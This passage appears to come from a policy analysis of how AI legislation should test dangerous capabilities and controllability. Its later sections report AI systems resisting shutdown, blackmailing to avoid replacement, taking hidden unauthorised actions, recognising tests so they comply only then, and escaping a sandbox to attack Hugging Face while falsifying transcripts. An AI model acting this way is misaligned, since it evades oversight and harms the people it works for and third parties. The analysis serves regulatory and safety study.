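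The FRONTIER Act relies more on the verifier, which would report on a very large developer at least every six months. To get a licence, the verifier would have to tell Commerce which benchmarks and methods it planned to use. King likes this arrangement because test methods written into a statute would soon be out of date. But two verifiers could test the same ability differently, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

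The bill requires Commerce to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days, which could reduce that problem. But *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists many other tasks for the same Under Secretary, including licensing the verifiers and reviewing every developer's incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill gives the office no money.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

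Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the verifier would judge a developer's precautions adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomes having one public standard for companies and verifiers.

There is a good case for some weighing of this kind. Medicines regulators approve drugs that occasionally kill patients if the drugs save many more. A rule that allowed no risk would ban every capable model. The benchmark also makes clear that a small chance of an enormous harm counts, while SB 53 leaves uncertain whether such a chance counts.

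The problem is that a more useful model needs less protection. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion. US agencies value a life at roughly $13 million, so those benefits would outweigh almost 4,000 expected deaths. The bill neither requires nor rules out this calculation. The comparison with medicine is also weaker than it looks, because a patient who takes a risky drug hopes to benefit from it, while the victims of a pathogen may never have used the model.

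A developer could pass the benchmark while leaving out a cheap safeguard if the benefits already outweighed the risk. British workplace safety law avoids this by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. If the FRONTIER Act added a similar duty, the benefits would still have to outweigh the risk, but developers would also have to take inexpensive precautions.

ARI's objection to letting companies do the cost-benefit analysis is correct about the decision to release a model, but it omits the verifier's role. A verifier could find a very large developer's precautions inadequate and recommend changes. The developer would have to respond in writing and publish a redacted report, but the bill has no separate penalty for releasing a model that fails the benchmark. Commerce could stop the release only if the catastrophic risk were imminent. Fathom wants the government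 to be able to make companies close such gaps earlier, which would fix the main weakness in the arrangement.

For developers below the top tier, nobody outside the company would apply the benchmark. An auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with similar people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this kind of laboratory biology.

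The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, in a real laboratory, on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in.

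Four of the people who had the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those who didn't (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. A rough calculation puts the interval for the difference at about −9 to +6 percentage points.

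The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. With the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models did better at keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added that analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

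The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most beginners to make a virus, but weak evidence about late-2026 models or what a skilled user could do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a large effect would not have shown that a beginner could carry out a whole project.

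### Why "no significant difference" does not mean safe

Suppose a developer runs a new trial with 75 people in each group. Four people succeed without the model (about 5%) and nine succeed with it (12%). The calculation, in percentage points, is:

difference = 12.0 − 5.3 = 6.7

standard error = 100 × √(0.053 × 0.947 ÷ 75 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 75) ≈ 4.6

95% interval = 6.7 ± 1.96 × 4.6 ≈ −2 to +16

The interval includes zero, so the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference". But it also includes a rise of 16 points, which would roughly quadruple the success rate. If the model really raised success from 5% to 12%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time.

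The importance of a 7-point rise in the success rate depends on how many people try. If 1,000 people with harmful aims made the attempt, about 70 more would succeed. Nobody knows how many such people there are, which is one reason for a legislature or regulator to set the acceptable rise openly instead of leaving it to a statistician.

Suppose the regulator decides that a rise of 10 points is unacceptable. One rule would treat a model as dangerous only if the trial proves that the rise is at least that large, and another would treat it as safe only if the trial proves that the rise is smaller. The invented model passes under the first rule and fails under the second on the same data, so the choice of rule determines whether the developer or the public gets the benefit of the doubt.

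The first rule also rewards poor research, because a small trial is less likely to prove anything. The second encourages larger trials, which can be very expensive. If the success rates stayed at 5% and 12%, each group would need about 650 people to bring the top of the interval down to 10 points. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues would then need about 1,300 people in a laboratory for eight weeks, and the developer might have a new model by the time the trial finished.

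A rule with three outcomes would be more practical:

> A model counts as above the threshold if the whole 95% interval is above it, and as below if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards required above the threshold until further testing shows which side the model is on.

The hypothetical model would get the stronger safeguards, but the developer could still sell it. When the evidence is uncertain, this rule puts most of the burden on the developer, which can afford more testing and knows the model best. A ban or a prison term would still need stronger proof.

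The EU code leans towards caution. It recognises the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and a company may proceed only after determining that the risks are acceptable. The FRONTIER Act is less clear. The government bears the burden of proof at a hearing on an emergency order, so doubt favours the developer, but the word "ensure" in the verifier's benchmark suggests that doubt should count against it. Treating the two stages differently would be reasonable, but the bill should make the difference explicit.

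### Developers' capability thresholds

Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with existing chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

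The first of these judgements is consistent with the trial, because Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the trial began and the beginners who took part were not trying to find the most harmful thing a model could do. The trial also provides little evidence about the higher threshold, because help with a novel weapon matters most for experts, not for people without the usual training, who benefit most from help with a known one.

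A law could use the same division to set different duties. It might require checks on users and strong filters for models that cross the lower threshold, and a regulator's approval before release for those that cross the higher one. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let each developer draw such distinctions, so two companies with equally capable models may reach different conclusions.

The EU code also requires companies to define at least one tier of risk that none of their models has reached, and to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. This partly answers Mowshowitz's concern, because if the estimate is roughly right, a company can prepare stronger safeguards before a test shows that it needs them.

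### Weak elicitation

A successful test proves that a model has an ability, but a test can also fail because the evaluators did not try hard enough to elicit it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with access to models received only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of them never uploaded an image for analysis. Participants with and without access both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so improving how people use models would probably help more than increasing how much they use them.

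According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches the abilities of likely misusers. Examples include fine-tuning the model and giving it more tools or computing time. A company might assume that likely misusers are unskilled and test too gently, even though a beginner can copy a good prompt that an expert has published. The law should therefore require evaluators to test with the best methods that a likely misuser could obtain, even if that person could not have invented them.

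Evaluators also need a version of the model with few safeguards. Otherwise they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, and someone may bypass the refusal soon after release. The EU code includes such versions among its examples of adequate access for outside evaluators. A model may also hide an ability when it detects a test, so measuring its abilities depends partly on whether it does what people ask.

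### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A model with a high score may then have just passed the danger level or be far beyond it.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%, although the doubling of its failure rate from 9.5% to 19% sounds like a real improvement in safety.

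The reduction matters even less if an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, two attempts would raise the chance of success from 81% to about 96%, compared with about 99% for the model without the data removal. But real attempts are not independent, since a model may fail the same hard task every time. To judge the change, a regulator would need to know which tasks the model could no longer do at all, as well as its average score.

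Moonshot later published the model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in, so a test of the original model measures only how dangerous it was on the day of release. Before a model's weights are published, evaluators should do this retraining themselves and use the retrained model's score.

Saturation is also a reason to keep particular tests out of the statute. King suggests that a model should count as a frontier model if it exceeds the compute threshold or scores high enough on benchmarks that Commerce designates and updates. This would cover efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. Developers might train their models to do badly on the published benchmarks, so Commerce would need to keep some questions secret. The FRONTIER Act already requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods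 obsolete, which gives verifiers a strong reason to replace saturated tests.

### Tools and training added after the test

A test result applies to the model, tools and computing time that the evaluators used. Customers can add tools in minutes, so the law has to specify which changes require a new test.

The EU code does this fairly well. A company must update its report on a model if further training, new tools or more computing time materially change what the model can do. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing it. Serious incidents and important advances in testing methods can also require an update. For the most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months even without such changes. It must also run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, which it can tie to time, training compute or new affordances.

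The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a model with a "substantial modification". The definition covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, only if the change "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is circular, because the developer needs the definition to find out whether an assessment is necessary. The definition covers only changes in deployment. If a developer trained a released model further and made it much better at hacking, but offered it to customers in the same way, the developer could argue that it had made no substantial modification. A regulator could reply that the further training had produced a new model, which also needs a report.

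Commerce would have to write criteria for substantial modifications, and could fix both problems by listing changes that always count. The list could include any further training that raises a score on a relevant test by a set amount, and access to any tool more powerful than those in the original test. It should also cover discoveries by outsiders, such as a prompt that makes a model far better at designing toxins. The developer has changed nothing in that case, but its old test result is no longer reliable. The bill deals with this only for the very largest developers, whose verifiers must report within seven days of determining that new information has made an earlier favourable finding invalid.

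## Testing for controllability

Controllability depends on people and equipment as well as on the model, so a regulator cannot measure it by examining the model alone. A test can examine three things:

- *Means:* whether the operator has a working way to stop or restrict the system.
- *Compliance:* whether the system stops or changes course when somebody tells it to.
- *Timely action:* whether people notice a problem and act before it does serious harm.

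Control requires a means of intervening, compliance by the system, and timely action, and a company can do well on two of these and still fail. For example, an agent that always obeys a working stop command can still delete a customer's records overnight if nobody is watching. The control loop that Barrett and colleagues borrow from safety engineering divides the same way. The actuator provides the means, compliance is a property of the process under control, and timely action depends on the sensor and the controller.

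### How to test each one

The means of control are the easiest to test, because the operator can send the stop command and check whether every copy of the system has stopped. Stopping a popular service everywhere at once would disrupt its customers, so the operator can stop one data centre at a time and move users to a backup. The test should also cover partial restrictions. In June, Anthropic had to suspend two models for everyone because it could not suspend them for foreign nationals alone.

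Testers can give the system a task, tell it to stop partway through, and record what it does. Compliance matters little if the operator can cut the power, but it matters more if the system has to finish safely, give up one account while it continues other work, or accept a correction. It also matters whenever the system has enough access to interfere with the command.

Timely action is mostly a test of the staff. Testers can add records of a simulated fault to the monitoring data without warning, then measure how long the staff take to respond. Many airports test their baggage screeners in this way, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of passengers' bags. The staff pass a drill if:

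time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time until serious harm

If an agent could do serious harm within 20 minutes, and staff need 12 minutes to notice, 5 to decide and 2 to stop the agent, they pass the drill with a minute to spare. An average of 19 minutes across drills would not be enough, because nearly half of them might take longer than 20. A rule should therefore set the share of drills that must finish in time, such as 95%.

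Noticing that an AI system has done something unauthorised can take far longer than stopping it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a model that gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January. The company did not discover the access until August.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act leaves untested

The pending U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop running a model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would do little to test that capability.

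| | Does the bill require it? | Does the bill test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Yes | Only after an emergency order, when the Secretary checks that the company carried it out |
| Compliance | Not directly, although interference with a shutdown instruction is a covered incident | No, and failures during structured testing are not covered incidents |
| Timely action | No | No |

The first official check of a company's shutdown system could therefore come during an emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security could probably use the bill's rulemaking power to require earlier tests, since a company can hardly show that it maintains a capability it has never tried, but the bill does not tell the Secretary to do so. The bill also requires the government to publish voluntary shutdown standards, but these are due 180 days after enactment, 90 days after the binding rule.

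Because structured testing is excluded, a developer whose model resisted half of its laboratory shutdown tests would not have to report it. A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that companies would run fewer and easier tests if every failure counted as an incident. A better compromise would be a periodic summary of all shutdown tests, including failures, with the same protection from fines that developers get for promptly reporting a harmless incident.

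### The ISO/IEC specification

Engineers have already worked out much of the vocabulary that such a rule would need. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a voluntary specification from the two main international standards bodies, describes a system as moving between states, such as running, paused and stopped. Whoever is in control has to be able to observe the current state and move the system into another one.

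The specification emphasizes the transfer of control, when a person takes over from the system or hands control back. Ideally, the transfer stays within reasonable limits of time and complexity and causes little interruption to either side. There can be uncertainty on both sides. For example, someone who stops an agent halfway through a batch of bank payments may not know which have already gone out. A test should therefore check both whether the agent stops and what the person can see at takeover.

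TS 8200 has separate provisions for verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it serves its purpose in actual use. Verification in TS 8200 includes functional tests, which would show whether a stop command works, and non-functional tests, which would cover qualities such as the command's speed under heavy load. TS 8200 also has separate requirements for systems that continue to learn, which is sensible because such systems may change after passing the tests.

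A 2023 ISO/IEC draft defines control as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any mismatch. By that definition, a company with a perfect off switch but no monitoring does not control its system, although it might satisfy the Kill Switch Act.

Legislators could not simply adopt the specification. It deliberately leaves open who controls the system, allowing "a human or another external agent", which could be a second AI system. A law meant to keep identified people in control would have to add that requirement. The text also costs 159 Swiss francs, so people would have to pay to read part of the law. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law.

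### How car makers combine severity and controllability

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, shows how a rule can measure danger and control separately and still combine them. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from no injuries (S0) to life-threatening or fatal ones (S3).
- *Exposure* describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, up to everyday driving (E4).
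- *Controllability* describes how many drivers, or other people involved, could avoid the harm. In the best class that still counts towards the result (C1), at least 99% of them could. In the next (C2) at least 90% could, and in the worst (C3) fewer than 90% could.

A table then gives the required safety level, from A (the least demanding) to D. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. These are the results for the highest severity:

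| Exposure | C1 (at least 99%) | C2 (at least 90%) | C3 (below 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (E1) | QM | QM | A |
| Low (E2) | QM | A | B |
| Medium (E3) | A | B | C |
| High (E4) | B | C | D |

The bottom row would apply to a fault that makes the steering pull to one side in everyday traffic. If fewer than 90% of drivers could correct the pull, the steering system has to meet level D. If the engineers limit the force of the pull so that at least 90% could correct it, the requirement falls to C, and at 99% it falls to B. The target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of operation at level D, and fewer than one per 10 million at levels C and B.

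Severity stays at S3 throughout, because a driver who fails to correct the pull may still die. An AI law could likewise let a developer with good controls take fewer other precautions while still treating the model as equally dangerous.

A legislature would need to make two changes to the car table before using it for AI. The table's highest severity class covers any fatal crash, so it treats one death and 50,000 deaths the same. A drafter should add a higher class for models that could cause mass casualties. The table also lets good controllability reduce the requirement for a fatal hazard to ordinary quality management if exposure is low enough. That may be acceptable for a rare fault in a car, but for these models the drafter should also set a minimum level of precaution that good controls cannot reduce.

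### What would replace the driver

The percentages in ISO 26262 refer to people, whom the standard assumes to be fit to drive and to have the necessary training. An AI system may have no equivalent of the driver, so a law has to specify whose performance counts. The person nearest to the system could be an office worker who has never seen the stop command, while the person able to stop it is an engineer at another company who is asleep.

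The closest substitute for the share of drivers who avoid harm is the share of dangerous episodes that people stop in time:

share stopped = share noticed in time × share of those in which the command gets through × share of those in which the system complies

Suppose the three figures are 95%, 99.9% and 99%. People would then stop about 94% of episodes, which falls in the middle class of the car standard. Perfect compliance would raise the result only to about 95%, whereas noticing 99.5% of episodes in time would raise it above 98%. In this hypothetical case, the developer would gain more from better monitoring than from a more obedient model.

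Tests must measure controllability in episodes where control is needed. A model that obeys 99% of routine stop commands may obey far less often when it is doing something it was told not to do, which is when stopping it matters most.

Drivers also make their mistakes on different roads and different days, but a million copies of one model can share a fault and all fail within the same hour. An AI system can therefore be much more dangerous than a car with the same percentage.

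Some companies will want to use a second AI system as the monitor. Testers can run an automated monitor through thousands of cases, which they could never do with a person. But the monitor needs controllability tests of its own, and if it is built on the same model as the agent, it may share the agent's faults.

### How much a clean record proves

The car standard's guidance suggests testing controllability with about 20 drivers. If all 20 cope, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 85% of drivers would, and under the standard this result counts as support for the 90% class. Proving that 99% of drivers would cope might not be feasible, according to the standard, because the test would need too many people.

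The same arithmetic applies to a system that passes every shutdown test. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials with no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million runs |
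|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 150,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A system that passes 300 shutdown tests without a failure could still fail 10,000 times in a million runs. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. A regulator should decide how many failures it is willing to accept in a year of use, then calculate the number of trials needed.

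Developers can afford to run large numbers of trials on software. If each trial took an agent an hour and cost $5, 300,000 trials would cost $1.5 million, a small sum for a leading developer. Making the trials independent is much harder.

A developer could run 300 trials by repeating each of 10 scenarios 30 times. If the system always reacts to a given scenario in the same way, the repetitions add no information and the developer effectively has 10 trials. The upper limit is then about 26% of scenarios instead of 1%. A rule that specified only the number of trials would encourage such repetition, so it should also specify the number of different scenarios.

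### Systems that can recognise a test

The assumption of independence fails more seriously if a system can tell a test from real use. The calculation assumes that every trial is a fair sample of the system's behaviour in real use, but a system that recognises a test may comply only during the test.

A model might recognise 95% of shutdown tests, always comply in those, and otherwise behave as it would in real use. Only about 15 of 300 clean trials would then reveal anything about real use, and the testers would not know which 15. The upper limit on the real failure rate would rise from 1% to 20%, or 200,000 failures in a million runs. If the model recognised every test, even a billion clean trials would put no limit on its failure rate in real use.

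Test awareness is already a practical problem. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's published safety assessment found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already raised the risk that test awareness was weakening the results of Anthropic's alignment tests.

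A mistake in the other direction can make a system look worse than it would be in real use. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the real internet. A model might do things in a supposed simulation that it would not do if it knew the consequences were real. Because the error can go in either direction, regulators cannot correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin to every score.

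One remedy is to test compliance during real use. An operator could instruct the system to stop in a small random sample of ordinary runs, perhaps one in 10,000, and record whether it did. The system would have no artificial scenario to recognise, and a user would lose a few minutes of work at most. The operator would exclude medical procedures and other tasks where an interruption could hurt someone.

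Stopping a system at random mostly measures whether it complies when little is at stake. A system might accept thousands of routine interruptions and still resist one that threatened a goal it had pursued for weeks. Random stops are therefore good evidence about ordinary faults, but weaker evidence about a system that chooses when to resist.

The Kill Switch Act would also need a small change to accommodate random stops. The bill excludes "structured testing" from covered incidents, so a company could argue that a system that resisted a random stop while serving real customers had only failed a test. The exclusion should apply only to systems isolated from real users and outside networks.

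### Measured responses to shutdown and replacement

Researchers have published few direct measurements of shutdown compliance, and the rates vary widely with the design of the test. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave several leading models of 2025 simple tasks and then told them that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown to finish the work, in up to 97% of runs. Some did so even when instructed not to.

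The wording and position of the instruction made a large difference to whether the models allowed shutdown. Surprisingly, they were less likely to obey an instruction to allow it if the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than if it was in the user's message. A regulator should therefore not accept a standing instruction as proof that a model will comply.

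Other tests measure how a model reacts to the threat of replacement, which is related to shutdown but distinct from it. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that in a study of 16 models at fictional companies, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one version of the test. The researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports a rate of 84% for the same model in a different test, where the replacement was supposedly more capable and had the same values.

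| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown before the tasks are finished | Leading models of 2025 | Interference in up to 97% of runs |
| Threat of replacement or a conflict of goals | Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail in 96 of 100 runs |
| Replacement by a more capable model with the same values | Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail in 84% of runs |
| The original blackmail test, after changes to training | Several later Claude models | No blackmail |
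| A simulated research task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them hidden |

The fall from 96% to zero is a real improvement on that test. Exame reports that Anthropic warned the later models might have been exposed to information about the test beforehand, so the result is weaker evidence about other situations. Even without that problem, if a later model did not show the behaviour in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

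The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from a 2026 follow-up that looked for other kinds of misconduct. The researchers warned that 20 runs per model, in scenarios chosen to find failures, could not support a general safety ranking. Still, 19 failures in 20 runs are enough to show that the failure was common in that scenario, because they are compatible with a true rate of roughly 75% to nearly 100%. It is much harder to prove with a small test that a problem doesn't exist.

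### What a pass should count for

Because of this difference, a law could treat the three kinds of test unequally. A model that fails a compliance test has a real fault, at least in that setting, so its developer should have to fix the fault or restrict the model. Passing should not by itself excuse the developer from other precautions, because the model may have recognised the test or been trained on similar ones.

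Tests of an operator's means of control are more trustworthy. An operator's ability to disconnect a data centre does not depend on the model's honesty, as long as the model has no access to the switch and has not copied itself elsewhere. Staff drills are also fairly reliable if staff do not know when to expect them.

Regulators can check some of the surrounding conditions without relying on the model's behaviour. Stix and colleagues recommend focusing on where a system works, what tools it has and what it is authorised to do, because researchers still know too little about how capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control. An inspector can establish whether an agent has a payment login much more confidently than whether the agent would misuse it. Limiting such access can also give staff more time to react, which makes the inequality above easier to satisfy.

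Developers could object that they would have little reason to train models to comply if passing brought them no benefit. Failing would still hurt them, though, and a long record of random stops in live use could count somewhat in their favor. Like incident reports, compliance tests also put careful developers at a disadvantage because they find more failures. The regulator could reduce this problem by having an outside evaluator run the same tests on every large developer's models.

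### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argues in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low, because the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. In February, the company had called the overall risk associated with Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", NDTV reported.

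On October 20, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

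That reasoning matters for a legal definition because it supports the conclusion that risk is low without showing that the models can be controlled. If the law used a single combined score, a regulator would see only that the risk was low. With separate scores, the regulator would also see that this result depended on the models' limited abilities, which could change with the next model.

The review is also relevant to timely action. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator who sees only the public version may therefore overestimate how quickly the company would notice a problem. Some secrecy is still justified, because a detailed account of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them.

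The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions during the publication process. Their criticism is more credible because the company could have suppressed it and did not, but a law should not rely on the company's restraint.

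Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, doubts that there is enough to audit yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could check. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on benchmarks. If Cotra is right, a statute that only required companies to hire an auditor would produce audit opinions that nobody could compare.

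A legislature can require comparable evidence before the science settles. For each controllability test, it could make developers disclose the number of trials and distinct scenarios, every failure, any signs that the system detected the test, and how long staff took to respond. Outside evaluators should be able to see the withheld examples under a duty of confidentiality and rerun a sample of the tests. Developers could ask a regulator to remove details that would help an attacker, but they should not be able to veto the evaluators' conclusions.

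## Applying the definitions to actual cases

A definition that reads well can still give a strange result when an official applies it to a real event. To check one, a drafter can take it apart and compare each piece with the facts. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and SB 53's clause on loss of control make a short example:

1. *Fix the facts, with their source and date.* In July, OpenAI thought its models had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. In August, outside investigators concluded that the models had mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.
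2. *Take one clause.* SB 53 requires a report when loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
3. *Test each element.* OpenAI's models were almost certainly frontier models. The company probably lost control of them, although the law does not define the phrase. There is no known death or injury.
4. *Record what is uncertain and whether it matters.* The meaning of "loss of control" is uncertain, but that makes no difference here because the clause fails without an injury. If the attack had shut down a service that a hospital relied on and a patient had been hurt, the undefined phrase would have decided the result.

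The table applies this method to four real events and an invented one to show whether the developer would have to file an incident report. The results assume that the two pending bills were already law and that the companies and models are large enough to fall under all the rules.

| Case | SB 53 (in force) | FRONTIER Act (pending) | AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | EU "serious incident" (in force) |
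|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Only if the deception clause applies | Yes | Depends on the testing exclusion | Depends on the data taken and the research exclusion |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | No | Probably | Depends on the testing exclusion | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Strike at Minab | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear | No, because military use is excluded |
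| Obedient model helps with a weapon, before any attack | No | No | No | No |
| The same model, after an attack | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Yes |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with the filters that normally block attacks switched off. The models ran as tens of thousands of separate agents, which should have had no contact with one another or the open internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its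 own test.

METR's numbers are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The legal results would be the same if 600 agents had joined the attack instead of 700.

In the State of California's text of SB 53, the exclusion for evaluations appears only in the clause on models that deceive their developer, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion arguably does not cover any deception that happened during the test.

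METR found that the agents had done extensive research into falsifying their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. A regulator could argue that the agents were deceiving OpenAI to subvert its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that a few small falsifications did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI would probably win on the point about risk, but whether it had nothing to report is less certain than KQED's account suggests.

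The break-in also came close to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It was an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded control, which fits two of the three routes the definition lists, but the harm was too small to meet it. A large developer would therefore have to consider such an event when it assesses the risks of using its models internally. The summaries it sends to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, however, so the public would not learn of the event from them. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents, but it will not include an event that does not qualify as one.

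The answer is simpler under the FRONTIER Act, because a loss of control is reportable even if it causes no harm. The U.S. House of Representatives text, like SB 53, excludes testing only in the deception clause. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the company would struggle to deny that it lost control. An agency could manage eighty reports from one of the largest developers, which weakens the worry that a reporting rule with no injury requirement would overwhelm it.

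An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The runs had ended by the time OpenAI understood what had happened, so an order to take its public products offline would have achieved little. Commerce would have had a better case for stopping further hacking tests until OpenAI repaired the isolation, if Commerce could show that another escape might cause a catastrophe.

### Whether an escaped agent is still being tested

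The AI Kill Switch Act has the broadest testing exclusion. It excludes all four kinds of covered incident when they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The U.S. House text defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to look for flaws. It does not define "other structured testing".

OpenAI's test may have stopped being red-teaming once the agents left the controlled environment. The company could still call it "other structured testing", and has a good argument from the wording. If all structured testing had to take place in a controlled environment, the drafters would not have needed to list that as a separate requirement for red-teaming. A regulator would reply that the "other" testing has to resemble red-teaming, and that Congress can't have meant to excuse an attack on a company that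 had no part in the test. The regulator's reading is better policy, but a court that stuck closely to the wording could side with OpenAI.

The bill also applies only to technology that a company offers to third parties. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes a test of two models, one of them unreleased. Even without the testing exclusion, the attack might therefore be a covered incident for the released model but not for the more capable, unreleased one.

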